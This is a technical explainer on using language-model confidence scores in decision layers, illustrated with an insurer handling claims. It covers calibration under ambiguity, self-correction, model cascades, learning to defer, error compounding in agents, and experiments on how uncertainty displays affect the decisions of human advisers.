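*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested whether confidence scores still work when uncertainty has different causes. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, answered the questions, and 16 methods scored the answers.

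The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for four of the methods, averaged over the models. A ratio of 0 means withholding the lowest-scoring answers works no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 means the score ranks the answers perfectly. Any answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong. Semantic density combines token probabilities with how similar in meaning other sampled answers are to the main one.

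| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

On average, all 16 methods did best when each question had a single answer. When a question has several valid answers, a model looks too uncertain. If ten answers are equally good, each may get a probability of 10%, and ten samples may have ten different meanings. The insurer's semantic-entropy score would then be 0, even though every answer is right.

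Ambiguity has the opposite effect. If the model assumes that the customer means her first flat and gives the same answer ten times, the score is 1. A threshold would therefore withhold a harmless answer about what the policy covers but release a risky answer about the wrong flat.

The newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, had the same problem. They don't expose token probabilities, so the researchers could test only five methods on them, and all five did worse when the test included the other kinds of question. Stated confidence held up best for GPT-5.4, falling from 0.625 to 0.542 in the full mix.

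The five main models asked for clarification on 0% to 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. The paper calls these answers uninstructed, but its prompt told the models to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer, so the low rates don't show how often the models would ask if the prompt allowed it.

A layer needs a separate signal for each reason an answer might not be accepted. It can look for missing details before it computes a score, as Sun's meeting planner did, and it can test whether the retrieved text contains an answer. If repeated answers differ, it can run its validation checks on each one. If the answers are compatible and all pass, that suggests the question has more than one valid answer, but contradictory answers such as "covered" and "not covered" can't both be right.

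### Retries and self-correction

A model that tries again without outside feedback, such as a retrieved clause or the reason a check failed, can only reconsider its own answer, and it may change a right answer to a wrong one.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes the result with two probabilities. CL is the chance that a right answer stays right, and CS is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If A is the accuracy before a round of correction, then:

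accuracy after the round = A × CL + (1 − A) × CS

If the insurer's model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 30% of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5% after one round and approaches 85.7% after many. At the same rates, a model that starts at 60% rises to 69%. The weaker model gains because it has more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to get wrong.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that Li found weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors were deeper. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports substantial gains from self-correction, especially on complex tasks. The gains appeared both with and without outside sources, but were steadier with them.

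Outside feedback helps partly by protecting right answers. If CL is 1, accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ(1 − A), which gives the insurer 96.6% after three rounds. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the errors left after each round are as easy to fix as the earlier ones. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models didn't make full use of good feedback, even when a stronger model wrote it. Their accuracy stayed below what they would have reached by applying all of the feedback.

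Retrying until an answer passes a check also raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose the model can't answer a question correctly and the check misses 10% of wrong answers. If the misses are independent, a wrong answer will pass within ten attempts 65% of the time. The insurer should therefore allow few retries, and only when it has new information to give the model.

### Cascades from a small model to a large one

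In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers every question. The layer keeps the answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the question to a larger model. If the small model costs cₛ per question, the large one costs cₗ and the layer escalates a share r of the questions, then:

expected cost per question = cₛ + r × cₗ

accuracy = (1 − r) × small model's accuracy on kept cases + r × large model's accuracy on escalated cases

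The cascade costs less than using the large model for everything only if r is below 1 − cₛ/cₗ.

Suppose the insurer's current small model costs 1p per question and a larger one costs 10p. The small model alone costs £10 a month and gets 900 of the 1,000 questions right. With a threshold of 0.90, the layer keeps 800 of its answers, of which 784 are right, and escalates the other 200 questions to the large model. This costs £10 + £20 = £30, compared with £100 for using the large model on every question. If the large model gets 170 of the 200 right, the cascade gets 954 right, or 95.4%.

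The 16 confident errors among the kept answers remain because those questions never go to the large model. A cascade also adds few right answers if both models fail on the same questions. The small model was already right on 116 of the 200 escalated questions. If the large model gets those 116 right but only 20 of the other 84, the insurer spends an extra £20 to gain 20 right answers instead of 54.

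### A cascade for scoring student work

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades on conversations in which students at Khan Academy, an online education provider, explained their mathematics to a chatbot. Each model judged whether a student had met a criterion, which gave 2,100 yes-or-no decisions. Three experts also judged each one, and their majority vote counted as correct. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 and split on 213.

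The small models' output included a confidence estimate with each judgment. The table compares three pairs of models using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts, corrected for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

| | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, experts unanimous | 82.4% | 90.9% | 99.4% |
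| Average confidence, experts split | 76.9% | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| AUROC of the confidence | 0.757 | 0.857 | 0.678 |
| Share escalated | 47% | 7% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.677 | 0.783 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.763 | 0.802 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.770 | 0.819 | 0.810 |
| Saving compared with large model alone | 49% | 76% | 81% |

All three small models were less confident when the experts disagreed. Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 100%, so no threshold could bring its cascade close to the large model's accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so its cascade escalated almost half the decisions and saved less.

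The results only partly support Burleigh's conclusion that the quality of the confidence signal determines whether a cascade works. Haiku had the best signal, but at the chosen threshold its cascade closed about half of the gap to Opus, while the Flash-Lite cascade closed about 60% of the gap to its own large model. The Haiku cascade's loss compared with Opus was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval included losses of up to 0.039. Haiku alone was only 0.036 behind Opus, so the result is also consistent with the cascade gaining nothing over Haiku.

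The large models also did poorly on the escalated cases. Opus raised kappa on these cases from Haiku's 0.211 to 0.471, still well below the 0.831 that Haiku scored on the cases it kept. The labels may be partly responsible, since a majority vote is a less certain standard when experts disagree.

### Escalating compared with asking again

An insurer with a slightly larger budget per question could ask the small model again or send more questions to a larger model. Li and Chen compared the two approaches in *JevCascade* using kev, an open family of decision-only models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. On 250 customer requests, a cascade from the smallest model to the middle one reached 76.0% accuracy at 2.4 times the cost of one small-model call. Asking the small model twice, with the answer options in a different order, reached 65.2% at 2.0 times the cost. On a smaller budget, the cascade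 reached 68.4% at 1.28 times the cost, while the best method of asking the small model again reached 66.8% at 1.44 times.

Asking the small model again improved accuracy little because it tended to rank the options the same way each time. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 32 passes through the smallest model gave 46.0% accuracy, while one pass through the middle model gave 72.4%. Extra passes did improve calibration, so they may be useful for deciding when to abstain.

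They also tested a cascade through all three model sizes. The next table gives costs in units of one small-model call, and a call to the largest model costs about 11 units.

| Questions | Small | Middle | Large | Cheapest cascade that matches the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 88.8% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 1.04 units |
| Science (SciQ) | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 1.80 units |
| Science (ARC) | 61.6% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 5.88 units |
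| Common sense | 58.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 5.43 units |
| Exams (MMLU) | 41.5% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 6.25 units |

On six of the seven datasets, the best cascade was slightly more accurate than the largest model alone, which is possible because smaller models get some questions right that larger ones get wrong. These results are for the best cascades found, so a threshold chosen in advance might do worse.

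The paper's formula underestimates the cost. It gives 1 + (u − 1)r, where r is the share of questions the layer escalates and u is the large model's cost per question, measured in small-model calls. The correct cost is 1 + ur, because the small model runs on every question, including those that are escalated. If the layer escalates everything, the paper's formula gives u instead of 1 + u.

Li and Chen also compared confidence-based escalation with escalating the same number of cases at random. Confidence-based escalation did better for the kev family on all five additional datasets, by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, but not always for the decider family. An insurer can run the same comparison on its own labeled cases before it pays for a cascade.

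### Learning to defer

The cost-based threshold in the previous section assumed that advisers are equally good at every case. Learning to defer drops this assumption and estimates both the model's and the person's chance of being right on each case. The layer defers when:

expected loss from the model's answer > expected loss from the person's answer + cost of asking

This can reverse the order given by a confidence score when a wrong answer costs the insurer £100 and a review costs £8.

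| Case | Draft right | Adviser right | Cost of sending | Cost of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear policy wording | 80% | 85% | £20 | £23 | Send |
| Empty house | 90% | 99% | £10 | £9 | Defer |

A single threshold of 0.89 would get both cases wrong, deferring the first and sending the second.

When the three experts in the student-work data split two to one, an expert picked at random would match the majority only 67% of the time. The small models were less confident on these decisions, so a confidence threshold tends to send people the cases on which a single person is least reliable. Those cases may need a second reviewer or a clearer rule.

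To use learning to defer, the insurer needs a record of how its advisers did on each kind of case, checked against a more reliable answer. A system can learn the answers and the deferral rule together, but Mozannar and Sontag proved in 2020 that common training methods can miss the best rule even with unlimited data, as Lin and colleagues explain in their survey of agents. Mozannar and Sontag's solution treats "defer" as one more possible answer.

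### Errors over many steps

An agent may take many steps before anyone sees a result. Suppose the insurer's agent handles a claim in 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the claim, the agent succeeds in about 67% of runs (0.98²⁰).

If a check catches 80% of step errors and the agent repairs every error caught, the chance of an uncaught error falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and the success rate rises to 0.996²⁰ = 92%. If the agent cannot repair errors and has to stop when the check finds one, it still completes at most 67% of claims, but most of the failures reach an adviser instead of a customer.

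If the check wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it causes about one needless stop per run. It catches only 0.32 real errors per run, so about three in four stops are false alarms. Advisers who handle these stops may start to ignore the warnings.

Real steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues describe two steps that each succeed half the time. If both depend on the same coin toss, they succeed or fail together and the run succeeds 50% of the time, although multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%. If one step succeeds only when the other fails, the run never succeeds. Multiplying the steps' confidence scores can therefore give the wrong probability of success for the run, even when each score is perfectly calibrated.

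Overconfidence instead makes the product of the steps' confidences too high. An agent that is 98% accurate at each step but states 99% confidence would predict 82% success over 20 steps instead of 67%. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had the larger effect on short chains of questions, so the product was too high. On longer simulated household tasks, success at one step made success at the next more likely, so multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave a figure that was too low.

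The product also falls with every extra step, so it may mostly measure the length of a run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by replacing the confidence scores with random numbers. Run length seemed to explain part of how well the product appeared to work on the shopping benchmark WebShop, but little of it on the REAL benchmark.

### Confidence in a whole run

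A layer can use an agent's estimate of whether the whole run will succeed instead of combining step scores. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before starting | AUROC afterwards |
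|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work didn't improve the ranking and may have made it worse, perhaps because a plausible solution distracted the agent from the difficulty of the task, but the differences were not statistically significant. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell during the work, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so an insurer that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

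Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so refitting the original scores would have worked just as well. For Claude and Gemini, they fell more for bad solutions, but this difference was not significant either.

Agents also judge data analysis poorly. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a repeat analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a rank correlation with the actual frequency of 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when it didn't.

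Comparing several runs of the same task can work better. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on four sets of tasks that required software tools. They took the best score of each type for every combination of model and task, then averaged the AUROCs.

| Type of score | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 |
| Agent's judgment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 |
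| Agreement between actions in different runs | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | 3 | 0.686 |

Picking the best score after seeing the results makes these averages optimistic. Individual scores were much less stable. For one model on telecom tasks, the average token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 over all turns but 0.23 over the first turn alone. Agreement between outcomes reached 0.87 for one model on airline tasks but fell to 0.34 for another on telecom tasks, where most runs failed and could fail in the same way. An agent that pays claims also can't repeat a live task three times, so the insurer would need a simulated copy of its systems.

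Other methods learn how to combine the signals. SAUP, from 2025, gives more weight to uncertainty at critical steps. Bouchard and Chauhan tested adaptations of SAUP, not exact reproductions, and the best had an average AUROC of only 0.434 on airline, telecom and retail tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a simple model to features of the confidence over the whole run. In its tests on eight benchmarks, the resulting scores were well calibrated and separated successful runs from failed ones.

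An average over all steps can hide poor calibration late in a run. Lin and colleagues measured calibration at checkpoints in runs of up to 50 steps and found late overconfidence that didn't show up when they pooled the checkpoints. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. The insurer should therefore check calibration separately at each point where its layer can intervene.

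### Thresholds for irreversible actions

Two runs can be equally likely to fail but need different responses. In one, the agent has misread a customer's claim and could fix the mistake by asking the customer. In the other, it has already paid the wrong person, so stopping it no longer helps. Lin and colleagues argue that a decision layer should estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, as well as the risk of failure. For a payment, intervening helps most just before the agent sends the money.

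The cost rule from the previous section gives each action its own threshold. If a review costs £8 and advisers are wrong 3% of the time, the threshold for a payment where an error would cost £2,000 is 1 − 0.03 − 8/2,000 = 0.966. For a document search that costs £5 to repeat if it fails, the threshold is below zero, so the agent should always go ahead without a review.

The probability compared with the payment threshold must cover everything the payment depends on. If the payment follows ten steps that are each 98% reliable and whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten were right is about 82%. A system that compared only the payment step's score of 0.98 with the threshold would wrongly approve the payment.

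A single thorough check just before the payment also causes fewer false alarms than a check at every step. Suppose it catches 80% of the claims that went wrong during the 20 steps and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. The insurer would make a wrong payment in about 7% of runs and needlessly stop about 3%. But the check would stop another 27% for real errors, and someone would have to redo work that earlier checks might have saved.

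If the insurer can't estimate the risk reliably, it can limit what the agent may do, for example by requiring an adviser's approval for every payment above £500. This limit works even when the agent assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, but it also delays correct payments.

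## Showing uncertainty to the people who decide

The earlier cost calculations assumed that the insurer's advisers get 3% of cases wrong, whatever draft they see. But a fluent wrong draft may sway them. Accepting machine advice that is wrong is called over-reliance. Showing the confidence score beside each draft is meant to help advisers know which drafts to doubt, but in most experiments such displays changed how people behaved without improving their decisions.

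### The cost of missed errors

Each month, 200 drafts score below the threshold and go to advisers, and 84 of them are wrong. If the advisers catch only 60% of the wrong drafts but never make a correct one wrong, they miss about 34 errors, which cost £3,360. Their time costs £1,600, and the 16 errors that never reach an adviser cost another £1,600. The total is £6,560, compared with £3,800 under the original assumption. Customers receive about 50 wrong answers a month instead of 22.

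Changing the threshold doesn't help much. If advisers catch a share k of the wrong drafts, the earlier rule for accepting a draft without review becomes:

p > 1 − c/(kL)

If advisers catch 60% of errors (k = 0.6), a review costs £8 (c) and a wrong answer loses £100 (L), the threshold is 0.87, so the same two bands go to advisers. If advisers caught fewer than 40% of errors, reviewing the 0.80 band would cost more than it saved. To recover the extra £2,760, the insurer has to change what advisers see or how they work.

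### Trust, agreement, checking and accuracy

Studies of uncertainty displays measure at least four outcomes: trust (how much people say they trust the system), agreement (how often their final answer matches the machine's), checking (what they do to verify an answer, such as opening a source), and accuracy (how often their final decision is right). Only accuracy directly changes the number of wrong answers customers receive.

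Improving one outcome may not improve another. In an experiment reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 500 people read about the risks of using language models for health information. Their trust fell, but they became no more confident about when to rely on a model. Greater agreement with a machine helps only when the machine is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the machine's predictions more often. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not change.

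### Uncertainty per answer, per step and per word

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured all four outcomes in one experiment. They gave 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

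The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar showing one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score. The last saw the answer with its less certain words shaded in red. The wording of the answers was otherwise the same.

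| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Agreement overall | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Per reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Per word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

The word-level display made people agree with the machine more often, but by about the same amount whether its answers were right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy canceled out. If 90% of the machine's answers had been right, the same shifts would have raised accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points, even though people would have been no better at spotting errors. With the drafts that the insurer's advisers see, 42% of which are wrong, the gain would be about 1 point.

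The step-level display reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They searched more than twice as often when the machine was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%). Most of the searches they skipped may therefore have been unnecessary, which would help explain why their accuracy didn't fall.

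None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, the time people took or their reported trust, but the per-answer and per-step displays made people less confident in their own answers.

The experiment doesn't show that a good score would fail. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's uncorrected scores, which are often too confident, and did not report how well those scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Each display also had its own visual design and method of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between groups.

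The results also suggest that a 60% catch rate for the insurer's advisers isn't especially pessimistic. Without a display, participants rejected only 48% of the wrong answers. They also rejected 17% of the right ones, and advisers who spoiled right drafts at that rate would cost the insurer about £2,000 more. But advisers may do better than the participants, who had no medical training, because advisers know their own policies.

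### What people infer from the wording

When people see only an answer, they judge its reliability from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgments with the models' own probabilities. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from an older model (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini) and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

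The models' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.746 to 0.781, compared with 0.589 to 0.602 for people's estimates. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. People's estimates were also further from the true accuracy than the models' probabilities, which they call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that was missing from the text.

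In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations with different lengths and wordings. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence in an answer, and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low one, both gaps were smaller.

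Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched the model's probability. Most knew too little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning helps the insurer only if the adviser can find a better answer.

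A designer who uses words instead of numbers also has to test the exact phrase. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, but reliance differed by 32 percentage points. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) asked 94 people to turn 14 expressions of uncertainty into probabilities. On average, they gave stronger expressions higher probabilities, so people at least agree on the general order.

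### A hedge that improved accuracy

An earlier experiment, whose measures Villavicencio and colleagues adapted, did find a benefit from hedging. It used eight yes-or-no medical questions with 404 participants. Half of the machine's answers were again wrong, and the experimenters added hedges to some of the answers.

| Group | Agreement | Final accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine answer, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
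| Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| Hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No machine answer | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy by 9 points. The impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People were less willing to use the system again after seeing first-person hedges, so a company that judged the two designs by user satisfaction might choose the less effective one.

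The last row is harder to reconcile with the case for showing uncertainty, because people who never saw a machine answer were at least as accurate as those who saw hedged ones, and faster. (For this group, the agreement figure is how often they independently reached the machine's answer.) Hedging offset most of the harm from showing unreliable answers, but there is no sign that people who saw hedged answers did better than people working alone.

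### Explanations of uncertainty and forecast bands

An adviser can't tell from a number why the system is uncertain. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether a written reason would help. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims that a model had labelled true or false. Everyone saw the model's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents it had used. One group also received an explanation of the uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents, and another received an ordinary explanation of the verdict. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

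The explanations made no significant difference to trust or to how often people used the verdict. On average, participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. But the explanations made people less likely to open every document. Of those who saw only the percentage, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% of those who received uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who received verdict explanations.

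People did respond to the percentage, using 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. This couldn't have helped them, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that both kinds of verdict were wrong equally often. The experiment shows that people act on a certainty figure even when it is unrelated to correctness. An insurer that shows advisers an untested score could make their decisions worse.

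Some displays fail because people misread them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs with 16 hospital nurses and ward managers, most of whom planned shifts as part of their job. The system drew a shaded band around each forecast, and an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

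Participants easily found the days on which they needed to change the staffing, with average scores of at least 0.94 out of 1, but scored only 0.28 to 0.50 when asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts. The band did not significantly change their performance on the planning questions, but it lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. The sample was only 16 people, and the researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks. Inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, because 12 of the participants were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who rated their own scheduling experience at an average of 4.8 out of 5.

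### Conditions under which displays have helped

Several experiments outside language models had better results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical diagnoses were more accurate when the machine's advice included confidence scores. According to Rollwagen and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that people screening for skin cancer relied on advice more appropriately when they saw uncertainty as a frequency. The insurer would then show "about 20 in 100 drafts like this one are wrong" instead of "confidence 0.80". *First Impressions* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability, though this result concerns trust rather than accuracy.

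A display of uncertainty seems to need three things to improve decisions. The score has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which it could not do in the fact-checking experiment. People have to understand the score, and many of the nurses and ward managers didn't. People also need a way to reach a better answer, which most of those Steyvers and colleagues tested lacked.

These conditions don't fully explain why first-person hedges worked and the per-answer score did not. Both experiments gave similar questions to people without medical expertise and let them search the web. Perhaps a plain "I'm not sure" is harder to ignore than a bar. The experimenters also chose which answers to hedge, while the bar showed whatever score the model gave. Nobody has compared the two displays using the same underlying scores.

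The display may also matter less than the evidence shown with it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the machine's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. For the burst-pipe draft, this suggests showing the adviser the full text of clause 12 as well as the 0.80 score.

### Why calibrated scores can mislead a rational adviser

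Even an adviser who understands a calibrated score perfectly may be unable to use it well. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves this for decisions with two options. The difficulty arises because the adviser has to combine the score with her own opinion, which is often based on information the model lacks.

Suppose the insurer's adviser looks at 200 drafts and feels either doubtful or confident about each one before she sees its score. The table gives the share of drafts that are right.

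| | Score 0.60 | Score 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser doubtful | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Adviser confident | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All drafts | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated. The adviser's feeling is informative too, since 80% of the drafts she is confident about are right, compared with 60% of the others. Suppose a draft is worth sending only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The best policy is then to send the two groups that are right 90% of the time and hold back the other two. So when she is confident, she should send drafts scored 0.60 and hold back drafts scored 0.80.

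A rational person wouldn't do that, because if she sends a draft at one score, she will also send it at a higher score when nothing else has changed. Under the best policy that follows this principle, she sends every draft except the 50 with a low score and a doubtful adviser, which means sending 50 drafts that are only 70% likely to be right. Better calibration can't fix this, because the score is already perfectly calibrated over all the drafts and is wrong only within each level of the adviser's confidence.

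Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further condition, which they call human-alignment. For any two cases, if both the person's confidence and the machine's score are at least as high in the second case as in the first, the chance of a positive outcome must be at least as high too. In symbols, for h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′:

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′)

Here h is the person's own confidence, b is the machine's, and Y = 1 means the draft is right. When this condition holds, they prove that some policy is both rational in the above sense and the best possible. If it holds only approximately, the most a rational person must lose grows in proportion to the violation.

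One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, when the adviser is doubtful, a score of 0.60 would become 0.30 and 0.80 would become 0.90. When she is confident, 0.60 would become 0.90 and 0.80 would become 0.70. She could then send every draft that shows 0.90, whether she is doubtful or confident. The insurer would have to record her confidence before showing her the score, and it would need enough labeled cases at each confidence level to fit a separate calibration.

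The practical gain from this correction appears small so far. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a study in which 703 participants saw some of the cards in a pile and guessed the color of a card drawn from it. They then saw a machine's calibrated probability and could change their guess. Among people who started with the worse guess, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the better one. However, the researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw, so the groups also had different information. When they kept the selection of cards the same and corrected only the machine's probabilities, the share of best guesses rose by about 2 percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for rounds in which people had started with the best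 guess.

Alignment may also make a score easier to learn from. An adviser with four levels of confidence and a score with 100 possible values would face 400 combinations, and without alignment, she may learn nothing about one from experience with another. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) expresses this as regret, the total loss over T decisions compared with the best policy. Without alignment, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and machine confidence levels. With perfect alignment, an algorithm can keep regret to the order of √(|H| × T × log T), regardless of the number of machine confidence levels.

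The result assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision. An adviser often won't, because a customer who gets a wrong answer may never complain. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested the algorithm on data from two experiments with people. Assuming alignment could still help the algorithm when alignment was imperfect. They did not test whether people themselves learn faster.

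### Hiding the draft, asking first and withholding doubtful answers

Instead of improving the display, the insurer can change when advisers see the draft, or whether they see it at all.

The mildest change is to show the customer's question and the relevant clause before the draft. The fact-checking results give some indirect support for this, because people opened fewer documents when they had a written explanation to read. A ready-made draft may likewise lead an adviser to read clause 12 less carefully. But none of these experiments tested the delay by itself.

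A stronger version requires the adviser to record an answer before seeing the draft. Warren and colleagues describe this as a form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. *First Impressions* reports that Li and colleagues combined a related approach, guided reflection, with explanations in a study of diabetes prediction, and that the combination lowered over-reliance and improved accuracy. Recording an answer first would also give the insurer the confidence ratings it needs to align its scores.

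People who answer before seeing the machine's answer may hold on to a wrong first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first, then saw the machine's answer and finally an explanation. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting machine answer by about 42%. After seeing the machine's answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, although the machine's past accuracy was about 76%. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The experiment had no group that saw the machine's answer first, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from answering first.

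The insurer would usually benefit if its advisers kept their first answers, because only 58% of the drafts below its threshold are right, while the advisers are assumed to be right 97% of the time when they haven't been influenced by a draft. Keeping a first answer would usually be a mistake where the machine is more accurate than the person even on its low-confidence cases.

The simplest option is to withhold doubtful drafts from advisers as well as customers. The hedging experiment gives the most direct evidence for this. When half of the machine's answers were wrong, people who saw no machine answers were 10 points more accurate than people who saw them without hedges, and took about a quarter less time. Nearly everyone in the group without machine answers searched the web instead, so the result depends on having another good source, which the insurer's advisers have.

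Withholding the draft may take more time when the adviser must write a long answer from scratch. If advisers catch 60% of errors with the draft visible, each case costs the insurer £24.80 on average, which is £8.00 for the review and £16.80 for missed errors. An adviser who works without the draft and is wrong 3% of the time costs an average of £3 per case in errors, plus the time taken. Withholding the draft is therefore cheaper if writing the answer takes less than £21.80 of the adviser's time, nearly three times the cost of a review.

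## Testing whether the layer improves decisions

The insurer has so far estimated the value of its layer from assumed figures, such as the share of wrong drafts its advisers catch. A test measures these figures instead. It has to cover the whole system, including the advisers, because a layer with a well-calibrated score can still do worse than a simpler arrangement.

### Choosing the decision and the rivals

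Before the test, the insurer writes down the decision being tested (what to send a customer who asks about cover), what counts as a wrong answer, and what each error, review and delay costs. It also freezes the model, prompts, checks and threshold. If it set the costs after seeing the results, it could choose ones that favor the layer.

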